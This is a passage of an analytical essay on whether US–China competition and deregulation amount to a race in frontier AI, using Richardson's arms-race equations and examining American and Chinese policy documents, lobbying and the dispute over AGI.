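# Are US–China competition and European deregulation driving a race in frontier AI?

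## What would count as a race between states in frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies do most of that work. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the best-known Chinese ones are DeepSeek and Alibaba. The US and Chinese governments both call leadership in AI a national priority, and American officials often describe the relationship as a race. The European Union is involved mainly as a lawmaker. The European Commission proposes its laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt them. The EU adopted the AI Act, its general law on AI, in 2024 and has since postponed parts of it in the name of competitiveness. Chatham House (2026) finds that the United States and China still dominate AI development,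 although worries about technological dependence are pushing more countries to build their own capabilities.

Several of the American companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Some expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, to follow soon afterwards.

Developing frontier AI takes researchers, money and compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. For at least a decade, developers using deep learning, the dominant method, have steadily improved performance by adding data and computing power, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). A government that can supply or withhold chips therefore has some influence over the pace of progress. Electricity is another bottleneck.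 In *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, the former White House cyber diplomat R. David Edelman said that people now measure data centres by their power supply rather than their chips. China is well placed on electricity. It generated more than twice as much as the United States in 2023, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from CSIS, another Washington think tank.

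Researchers have long worked across borders. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) describes a field more interconnected than ever, even though the United States has cooled its research ties with China and, between 2018 and 2022, investigated Chinese researchers working in America. The two countries fund AI differently. American developers draw on deep capital markets and on the advertising and other revenue of the big technology companies. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, cited estimates that American spending on data centres and computing infrastructure would reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027. In China, state planning steers more of the investment, and the technology companies are worth far less. CSIS put the combined market value of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi at $1.22 trillion in January 2026, about 27 per cent of that of the American chip designer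 Nvidia.

### Four contests with one name

People use the word "race" for at least four different things, and evidence for one of them can be poor evidence for another.

The most ordinary kind of race is between companies competing for customers, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. It would continue even if the US and Chinese governments lost interest in AI. Nationality often has little effect on which model customers choose. CSIS notes that Airbnb, an American company, relies on Alibaba's Qwen model for its customer service, and Edelman said that American firms privately admit to running Chinese models, despite being uneasy about them, because they cost 5 per cent as much.

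States also compete for industry, meaning factories, exports, jobs and a secure place in the supply chain. China's "AI+" initiative, which promotes AI across the whole economy, is one example. Edelman recalls another, 5G, the mobile-phone standard that the United States rolled out at home while relying on foreign hardware. Losing this kind of competition hurts, but both countries can still end up richer.

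An arms race is narrower. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, describes arms races as enduring rivalries between pairs of hostile powers which "prompt competitive acquisition of military capability". AI has many military uses, and *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025) treats them as overlapping competitions in nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare rather than as a single race. But the label has spread well beyond weapons. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", and the Trump administration uses this language to defend policies that include more energy production and lighter regulation of AI companies. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("the dangerous image of an AI arms race"), argue that the metaphor distorts what is happening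 and propose "geopolitical innovation race" instead. Their research group, PEASEC, finds economic and security interests mixed with a wish for status, which is one reason the categories are hard to separate in practice.

A race could also mean a contest to reach AGI first. Some writers believe that the first country to get there could dominate all the others, leaving no benefit in coming second. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. But there is no clear point at which AGI is reached. "We're not gonna get some big memo once we reach AGI," Edelman said, and he thought one could argue that a form of AGI already exists. Chan saw this contest as mainly between the American companies, and some scholars go further and call the version between states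 a Western fiction.

### How one side's effort can feed the other's

Two countries that both spend heavily on AI are racing only if one side's effort raises the other's. The best-known account of how that happens is the security dilemma. The essay *Are you really in a race?* describes it as a state acting to make itself more secure, another state reacting, and both ending up less secure. This can happen even if neither wants a fight, because one state's precaution can look like a threat to the other. Precautions and threats look much alike in AI, since the same data centre can train a model for hospitals or one for breaking into computer networks. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is also harder to count than planes and missiles. Each government therefore has to guess at the other's strength, and a nervous government will overestimate it.

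American limits on chip sales to China show how these steps could unfold. Washington restricts chips to protect a lead. Beijing sees an attempt at containment and pays for a chip industry of its own. Washington then sees a rival preparing to do without American suppliers and feels its worry was justified. This is only a sketch, which assumes that both sides would be content with security. If one of them does want dominance, the other is right to be afraid, and reassurance will not help.

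Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, put the idea of action and reaction into two equations. Let x be one country's level of arms and y the other's:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side is the speed at which a country's effort changes. In the first equation, each unit of the rival's effort adds k to that speed, and each unit of the country's own effort subtracts a, because effort costs money and people tire of it. Richardson thought of the constant g as a grievance, but for AI it makes more sense to let it stand for every motive that does not depend on the rival's effort. The letters l, b and h are the corresponding constants for the other country.

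If two identical countries have a = 0.5, k = 0.3 and g = 10, in any unit of effort, then x and y are equal and effort stops changing when 0.3x − 0.5x + 10 = 0. This gives x = g/(a − k) = 10/0.2 = 50. Without the reaction (k = 0), each country would settle at g/a = 10/0.5 = 20. So each country would have produced 20 of its 50 units anyway, and the other 30 come from the two countries reacting to each other. The dispute over whether a race exists is largely about how much of each country's effort is this kind of reaction.

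If both countries start at 20 and adjust once a year, their effort rises to 26, then 30.8, then 34.6, and each increase is four fifths the size of the one before. With k = 0.6, effort rises by 12 in the first year, 13.2 in the second and 14.5 in the third, and it never stops rising. Effort settles if a is greater than k for identical countries, or if ab is greater than kl for unequal ones. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) interpret ab as economic self-restraint and kl as mutual fear. When ab is only slightly greater than kl, a small increase in fear greatly raises the level at which effort settles. In the example, each country settles at 100 with k = 0.4 and at 200 with k = 0.45.

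Because the condition multiplies k by l, a one-sided reaction cannot escalate without limit. Suppose the first country ignores the second (k = 0) while the second still reacts to the first (l = 0.3). The first settles at 20 and the second at 32. The second country is reacting, but it would be an exaggeration to call this a race. Both figures are well below 50, so a country that stops reacting lowers its rival's effort along with its own.

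Legislative debate and the time it takes to build data centres delay a country's response, which makes matters worse. Faria and Martynyuk show that two countries that would settle into a balance if they responded at once can swing ever more widely around it if they respond late. Their model assumes that each country is slow to respond to its own burden as well as to its rival. If the rates in the example are yearly, their formula puts the threshold for these growing swings at a delay of just under two years.

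These countries are imaginary, and the equations have not fitted real ones very well. Richardson himself said that they described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence of stable equations of this type in military spending. India and Pakistan looked like one of the better cases for the years 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. For AI, it is not even obvious what x should measure. Spending is the easiest thing to count, but it is an input, and countries differ in how much capability they get for their money. I would not trust a precise estimate of k for the United States or China, but the equations are useful because they show what follows from claiming that one country is reacting to another.

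### Telling reaction from other causes

Smith describes a deeper difficulty, the identification problem, which is that different causes can produce the same data. Richardson saw exponential growth in European military spending between 1908 and 1914 and took it as support for his model. But domestic processes can also make spending grow exponentially, even when no country is reacting to another.

A similar problem arises in AI when companies within one country compete. If a country has four AI companies, each with a = 0.5 and g = 10, and each reacts at a rate of 0.1 to each of the other three, every company settles at 10/(0.5 − 0.3) = 50. The two rival countries reached the same level, but this example has no foreign rival. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell the two situations apart.

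The first alternative to rivalry between states is commercial profit. Companies build data centres because they expect to sell the output and fear losing sales to domestic competitors. The second is technical opportunity. If more compute reliably gives better models, developers in every country will want more of it at about the same time, whether or not they are watching each other. The third is domestic politics. A government may favour data centres or light rules for the sake of jobs, voters or an industry with good access to ministers. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith cites, thought that even military arms races were mostly inner-directed in this way. Any of these can raise a country's effort even if it does not react to its foreign rival at all.

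Timing is the simplest test, since a reaction has to come after its cause. For example, the Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile successfully in August 1957, but the timeline in *Are you really in a race?* lists a failed American long-range missile test in June of that year. The Soviet success may explain why the Americans hurried afterwards, but not why they already had a missile to test. For data centres, the date to compare is when somebody committed the money, because completion comes much later and, as Edelman noted, many of the projects that American companies announce are not yet on a path to completion. Timing is better at ruling out a reaction than at proving one. Governments also act on what they expect a rival to do, and two countries may move together because both have noticed the same technical advance.

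Politicians' stated reasons are easy to find, but they are weak evidence of motive. Donald Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2018 China's leadership, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), ordered the country to take the high ground in core AI technologies. Senator Ted Cruz has said that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, and not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". A senator might say this because he fears China, but also because he has always disliked regulation or has a data centre planned for his state. Edelman, who has worked on these questions in government, regards race talk in the United States as largely "a rationalization of policy" after the fact, though he thinks the race is more deeply built into Chinese policy. Speeches can also mislead the other side. Nikita Khrushchev, for example, boasted that the Soviet Union was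 turning out missiles "like sausages" when it had hardly any.

A government's statements about a race deserve more weight when it backs them with spending or legislation, or by giving up sales. The American record is mixed by that standard. Rendall and colleagues point to the repeated loosening of export controls, which allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

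Whether the two sides want the same thing matters most for the contest over AGI. Chan describes the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously and want it in factories, hospitals and government offices, but AGI is mostly not their overriding aim. CSIS draws a similar contrast between American investors' bet on AGI and China's narrower investments in applications. If that is right, the two states are not racing to AGI, but they may still be reacting to each other's moves. Smith gives the example of castle design and siege equipment, which developed in competition although neither side was trying to build what the other had.

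The hardest and most important test is to ask what would have happened without the rival, which is the comparison between 50 and 20 in the worked example. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove many of the scientists behind the Manhattan Project, which at its peak took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in a year. Yet *Are you really in a race?* dates Hitler's decision against such a programme to June 1942. It suggests that the mistaken fear brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, which is plausible but impossible to check. In the late 1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. In 1961 it estimated that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about forty. In both cases the United States reacted to a rival that was not racing, so the y in Richardson's first equation should strictly be what the first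 country believes about the second.

Nobody can observe how AI would have developed over the past few years without China or the United States. The nearest substitute is an episode in which pressure from the foreign rival changed while profits, technology and domestic politics stayed much the same. A new export rule or a rival's unexpectedly strong model might qualify. If spending and laws hardly change after several such episodes, the reaction to the rival is probably small, regardless of what politicians say in speeches.

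## How far does American AI policy respond to China?

American politicians of both parties want to stay ahead of China in AI. In his farewell address of 15 January 2025, Joe Biden warned that AI could create new threats but insisted that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes that address and a Senate hearing of May 2025, at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". A goal that both parties share explains little about why one administration regulates AI companies and the next one stops. The decisions themselves, and the reasons officials wrote into them, are better evidence of how far policy responds to China.

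### From the Manhattan Project proposal to the AI Action Plan

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which it expected to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This was the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The proposal was plainly a response to China. The commission found that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the lead varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Commissioner Jacob Helberg argued that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power.

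Helberg's argument would apply to any important technology, and it does not show that China had its own AGI programme. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

Some people who feared China also opposed the proposed Manhattan Project for AGI. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the military contractor Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Donald Trump's inauguration to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In March 2025, however, Wang joined the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in opposing the project. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* reports that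 they expected an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence to provoke fierce Chinese retaliation, possibly a cyberattack. The commission can only advise, so its proposal is much better evidence of what some influential people believed than of what the government would pay for.

China features much less in the new administration's first decisions on AI. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025) three days later. In its purpose clause, he credited American success to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit, and demanded AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The policy clause, which appears in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, commits the country to global dominance in AI for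 the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Neither clause names China. The goal of dominance implies a rival, but the specific complaint in the purpose clause is about domestic politics.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's order, and the release prompted new calls for deregulation. David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", said that R1 proved how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung American AI companies". R1 may have made the decision easier to defend, but it can hardly have caused it, since the two came on the same day. Sacks used R1 to argue for lighter rules at home, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used it to argue for tighter limits on chip sales in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. *The three main doctrines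 on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites the essay for his view that companies in democracies must have better models than China's.

The administration put the race at the centre of its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title. Transformer quotes the plan's first line as "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes another sentence, that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Neither sentence names the opponent, but readers in China understood that it meant their country. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that the opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

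Many of the plan's measures have little to do with China. The administration proposed to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data-centre projects, discourage states from regulating AI and buy more AI for the government, above all for the Pentagon. An American AI company would want all of this even if its only competitors were American. Other measures make sense only against a foreign adversary, such as denying it advanced compute and pressing allies to do the same. The word "race" in the plan's title covers both kinds of measure, so a reader who takes it at face value will overestimate how much of the plan responds to China.

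### Copying and access in 2026

By 2026 the American complaint about Chinese developers had shifted to distillation, which means querying a strong model many times, collecting its answers and training a cheaper model to imitate them. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Chinese laboratories were doing this at scale, and called it "the mass IP theft of the AI age" (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026). He did not estimate how much of any Chinese model's ability comes from copying.

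The accusation is somewhat at odds with Sacks's earlier treatment of R1 as proof of a formidable competitor. If Chinese developers depend on copying the answers of American models, they are better at following than at overtaking, and faster American progress gives them better models to copy. That would be a reason to guard American models more closely, but not much of a reason to loosen the rules for the companies that make them.

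The White House acknowledged the problem in a public memo in April 2026, but Feith says it had taken no action by June. A bill before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would have the government identify foreign actors who extract the technical features of closed American models and share that information with the models' owners. Both the memo and the bill respond directly to Chinese behaviour, but they are modest responses to what Feith describes as theft on an enormous scale.

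The national-security memorandum on AI and the brief suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's strongest models, both in June 2026, are less closely linked to China. National security also covers other hostile states and criminal hackers, and most foreign nationals are not Chinese. Fear of the models themselves could explain a good deal of both measures. Feith told the senators that Anthropic's Mythos model was a warning of how powerful AI could become in cyber operations, and that he expected similar moments in biology. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes how, by the start of August, demands for control over dangerous models had come into conflict with demands for acceleration, leaving Anthropic and OpenAI caught between them.

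Allies had worried for some time about losing access to American models. R. David Edelman, the former cyber diplomat, said on the Brookings podcast that the main topic he heard discussed at the Munich Security Conference was European anxiety about depending on American technology. Europeans asked what would happen to their companies if Washington put export controls on the models those companies relied on.

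Cutting off foreign users might not delay China much. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models how long different groups take to find a substitute for a model they cannot use. A well-funded adversary can steal the model, distil it, buy access through a middleman or turn to a comparable foreign one. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, often lack these options. Commey assumes that the adversary finds a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and the defenders at 0.70, which gives average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. The rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for China. Commey also stresses that restriction can still be the better policy, because it keeps a dangerous model from petty criminals who have no substitute. But if distillation is as easy as Feith fears, a general ban on foreign users is a poor way to hold back Beijing.

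### Who makes the China argument, and what they want

American interests may be using China to get what they would want anyway. *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, April 2026) explores this possibility, tracing how technology companies and investors have used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Transformer's investigation, published the following month, draws heavily on the paper and was written by one of its four authors, so the two are not independent evidence. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which appears in the investigation as a backer of organisations that shaped Biden's policy.

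In 2017, soon after China published its national AI plan, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for billions of dollars of public money. He told American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way and that OpenAI could not keep up without help. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won large contracts. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

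More recently, lobbyists have used the argument against regulation. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose it because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, advertised on television and Facebook about the race, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. A political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised more than $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race idea a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them patronage from their own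 government and perhaps from others.

OpenAI's submission to the government on the Action Plan is the most telling of these documents. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the company argued that copyright restrictions would damage American prospects in the AGI race. It could be right, since a company that may not train on certain data is at some disadvantage against one that may. But free use of other people's books and articles would save OpenAI money, so it would have had a motive to ask for looser rules even if there were no Chinese laboratories.

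American companies also use China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tight limits on chip exports so that China cannot build powerful AI first, whereas the chipmaker Nvidia says that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". The Biden and Trump administrations have differed in a similar way. Several of Biden's advisers thought AGI was close and would give whoever had it first a lasting advantage, so they tried to deny China the means to build it. In the Trump administration, Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change partly to American technology companies that had earned as much as they could under the hardware controls and were looking for markets abroad.

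Between 2024 and 2025, American policy and the group of people with access to the White House both changed much more than China did. Under Biden, according to Transformer, influence lay with Schmidt, the think tank RAND and a network of foundations concerned about catastrophic risk. Under Trump, it lay with venture investors and the companies they backed. Several of those companies and their executives gave a million dollars each to the inauguration fund. Some people in both groups sincerely fear China, and a financial stake does not make an argument wrong. But if the same threat can justify both denying China chips and selling them to it, the threat alone cannot explain which policy the government chooses.

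China can still affect American policy when lobbyists use it as a pretext. Samm Sacks said of Washington, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If she is right, some measures passed because legislators were afraid of China, even though the lobbyists behind them had other motives. Governments react to what they believe about a rival, so lobbyists can strengthen the reaction even if China does nothing.

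### Did the race begin as a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori and colleagues quote at length. He argues that the story of two countries racing to dominate the world "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He reasons that nobody can race alone, and that almost everyone who tells the strong version of this story is in the West, where many of them stand to gain from it. In his view, the actual race to AGI is mainly between companies based in the United States. The Wire China has published a similar view, calling the story of two countries racing to AGI powerful but misleading.

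Ó hÉigeartaigh now disputes that China is trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate the world, a narrower claim than the word "fiction" suggests. He also warns that Americans who act as though China were doing this could persuade it to try. He does not deny that the two countries compete, and he thinks it plausible that the country with the best AI could at some point turn its lead into a lasting global advantage. He was readier to see a real contest in 2018, when *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) held that race rhetoric also reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announcement of ambitious goals for global leadership.

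Feith argues the other side in his testimony, although he was not answering Ó hÉigeartaigh. He describes China as a rival with world-class engineers, enormous energy resources, sophisticated companies and a government able to mobilise them. He says governments can already use AI to follow individuals through their voices, faces, movements and purchases, and that Beijing could build such tools into a state without restraints and then export them. He sees the contest as being over whether AI will serve systems that restrain power or concentrate it. The historian Ferguson (2026) also considers the superpower rivalry real, and describes it as one of two barely controlled races, the other being between a handful of companies.

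Most of what Feith fears does not depend on AGI, because a government that puts today's AI into its police and armed forces is dangerous enough. So Ó hÉigeartaigh could be right about what China is aiming for and Feith about what it could do, though they would still disagree about policy. Feith's case supports keeping chips and models out of Chinese hands. It gives much less support to dropping safety tests for American models, because winning a race to AGI would not by itself stop China from using weaker AI for surveillance. Feith endorses light regulation at home and argues that it is compatible with export controls, but he does not claim that the Chinese threat requires it.

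He also complains at length in his testimony that Washington is not behaving as if it were in a race. Besides the lack of action on distillation, he points out that the government was adding Chinese companies to its trade blacklist at the slowest pace in a decade, and that it shelved one rule after Beijing threatened retaliation. Rendall and colleagues add that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, targeted all probationary employees in early 2025, which meant dismissing most of the federal staff who worked on AI. The government would presumably have kept them if it believed its survival depended on AI. Rendall and colleagues also see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

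American officials' estimates of China's strength have changed more than their policy recommendations. In January 2025 Sacks called the race very competitive and used this to defend deregulation. By June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Chinese were "trailing substantially", and Trump said America was leading "by a lot", but the administration still wanted light regulation and more energy for data centres. This suggests that China's position probably has little effect on the policy, although a country that is ahead can reasonably want to protect its lead.

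### What would have happened without China

Congress set up this commission to study relations with China, so without China the commission would not have proposed a Manhattan Project. Somebody else might have, because OpenAI was asking the government for billions of dollars as early as 2017, but the request would have been much weaker without a foreign opponent. The limits on chip sales to China and the April 2026 memo on distillation are also responses to China almost by definition.

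Trump would very probably have revoked Biden's order even without competition from China. He would very probably have issued most of Executive Order 14179 too, since the clauses that explain its purpose criticize ideological bias and don't mention China. Lighter rules for developers and looser copyright benefit companies with access to the administration, and domestic competition would give those companies reason to want them even without Chinese rivals. In Richardson's model, these decisions belong mostly to g, the term for motives unrelated to a rival.

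Some parts of the Action Plan respond to China more than others. Without China, there would probably still have been a plan to deregulate and build data centres, under another title. It would not have included the measures to deny compute to adversaries, and it would have treated military purchases with less urgency. It is harder to tell how far the drive to export American technology responds to China. American companies want foreign customers in any case, but Sacks explicitly presented the policy as a way to keep the world from running on Chinese systems.

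The link to China is least certain for the decisions of June 2026. A country whose armed forces use AI would need a national-security policy for it even if China were friendly, and any government would worry about models that can break into computer networks. The suspension was aimed at foreigners in general, which suggests that this worry motivated it. China may still have made officials quicker to act.

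The China argument may now matter most for data centres. Companies would want to build them for profit anyway, but Edelman says that AI has become unpopular with American voters and that communities increasingly resist nearby data centres. The head of the American Edge Project has blamed Chinese propaganda for a campaign to stop their construction. As it becomes harder to persuade people of the local benefits, politicians who want data centres built have more reason to talk about China, regardless of what China is doing.

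## How far does Chinese AI policy respond to the United States, and does it seek the same goal?

Chinese leaders make AI policy through published plans and speeches. The Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, sets the direction, and the State Council, China's cabinet, turns it into instructions for ministries and provinces. Much of the money comes from lower levels of government, and CSIS reports that 80 per cent of the competition for government support takes place at the local level. A national plan therefore shows fairly well what the leadership wants officials to work on, but it is a poor guide to how much anyone will spend.

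### From the 2017 plan to Xi's 2026 speech

In July 2017 the State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which called for China to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, make a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025 and generally lead the world by 2030 (China Justice Observer, *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). A goal of leading the world assumes rivals, and the United States was the obvious one. But the plan came before the American measures that most affect Chinese policy today, so it cannot have been a reaction to them. Those measures are the first Trump administration's move to stop the technology company Huawei from having its chips made in Taiwan, and Biden's chip controls of October 2022.

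One principle of the 2017 plan, according to DataGovHub's *China AI Strategy*, was to use the socialist system to concentrate resources on major AI projects. But the resulting "megaproject" received only $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China is racing to AGI.

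Xi Jinping spoke more urgently in April 2025, at the Politburo's second study session on AI. The first was in October 2018. He told his colleagues to "win superiority" in AI, face the gaps in China's abilities and master high-end chips and basic software. The official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), lists tax policy, government procurement and other kinds of support, but no sums. It mentions neither the United States nor AGI. Reuters' *Xi calls for AI self-reliance amid tariff war with United States* (2025) linked the speech to the trade dispute and the technology gap between the two countries, which is reasonable for the passages on chips. However, ChinaTalk found that Xi mostly repeated themes familiar since 2018. The tariffs, and DeepSeek's success three months earlier, may have made him more insistent without changing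 the direction of policy.

In August 2025 the State Council set detailed targets for the "AI+" (or "AI Plus") initiative in its *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), which it sent to every province and ministry. The document includes instructions on subjects as varied as crop breeding, elder care and public tenders. The targets are for more than 70 per cent of intended users to have new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027, for 90 per cent to have them by 2030, and for China to be a "smart society" by 2035. The State Council also told officials to support AI chips, very large computing clusters and long-term investment. It asked for research on models along several technical paths and did not mention AGI.

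China's AI Plus initiative appeared in the government's 2024 work report, before DeepSeek released its R1 model and Trump returned to office, so neither event can have caused it. According to The Wire China, the government is pursuing the initiative because it wants the domestic economy to depend less on low-cost exports and expects AI to help.

Rivalry is much more prominent in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026. In it, China's leaders warn that rivalry between major countries is more intense than ever and resolve to take the initiative in "fierce international competition" (EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*). They also promise "extraordinary measures", which cover AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI*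 (2026). In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan (2026) described these measures as a way to break through American-led export controls, above all on chips.

Chan also told the committee that embodied AI, meaning AI in robots, cars and other machines, was a major priority of the plan and a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the plan also prioritises a move to "intelligentised" warfare, centred on AI and unmanned systems. That goal makes little sense without a possible enemy, although the United States need not be the only one.

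China's leadership has also made AI part of its diplomacy. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan that called for global solidarity, safe and fair AI, and common technical standards. The White House published its own Action Plan the same month, which made the contrast between the two conspicuous, but Xi had proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative well before either document.

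Xi himself gave the conference's opening speech in July 2026. The full text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), does not mention AGI. It names the United States only as the place where scholars first proposed artificial intelligence, at a workshop in New Hampshire seventy years earlier. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places and said that 30 countries would get an AI weather-warning system. He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) connects this complaint with American limits on China's access to technology.

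At the same conference, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* counts 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China called the organization a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and a way to get poorer countries to use Chinese technology.

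China responds to the United States most clearly in chips. Chan says that the controls under Trump and Biden pushed China's chip programme "into high gear", although China had set out its ambitions in 2014 and had been building the industry for decades. AI Plus seems to be much less of a response, since the Chinese government would probably still want more productive factories and hospitals if the United States lost interest in AI. In Richardson's second equation, the effort to replace American chips belongs largely to l, China's rate of reaction, while most of AI Plus belongs to h, the motives that do not depend on its rival.

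### What Beijing says about a race

Chinese officials tend to reject the idea of a race when they address foreigners. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition". In Shanghai, Xi called for "a symphony of international cooperation" instead of a solo performance by one country.

*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay by Edemilson Paraná in the state magazine Beijing Review, gives a fuller version of this view. Paraná accepts that the rivalry is real but thinks talk of a race can become self-fulfilling. If each side assumes the other will exploit any restraint, both will think it rational to speed up. He compares the cycle of American restrictions and Chinese self-reliance to a security dilemma. The essay is an outside contributor's opinion, but its argument suits Beijing, and the magazine ran it days after Xi and Trump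 met in Washington and discussed AI.

Chinese leaders and their advisers use more competitive language at home than abroad. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Xi's call to "win superiority" dates from the same period. China is behind and needs foreign customers and components, so it has good reason to speak of cooperation abroad while it tries to catch up at home. Xi may sincerely want both. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from his conference speech that China has stopped competing, or from Gao's article that it is racing to AGI.

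### The dispute over AGI

Chan doubts that AGI is Beijing's overriding aim and argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that China is competing instead on efficiency, adoption and integration into the physical world. Efficiency means getting more out of scarce chips, for example by storing a model's numbers at lower precision so that it needs less memory. Adoption includes giving models away so that developers in other countries build on them. Physical integration means putting AI into robots, self-driving cars and phones that can order food or book tickets. Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu, who works on China and AI policy in his office, hold a similar view and, as CSIS reports, think AGI is distracting American firms.

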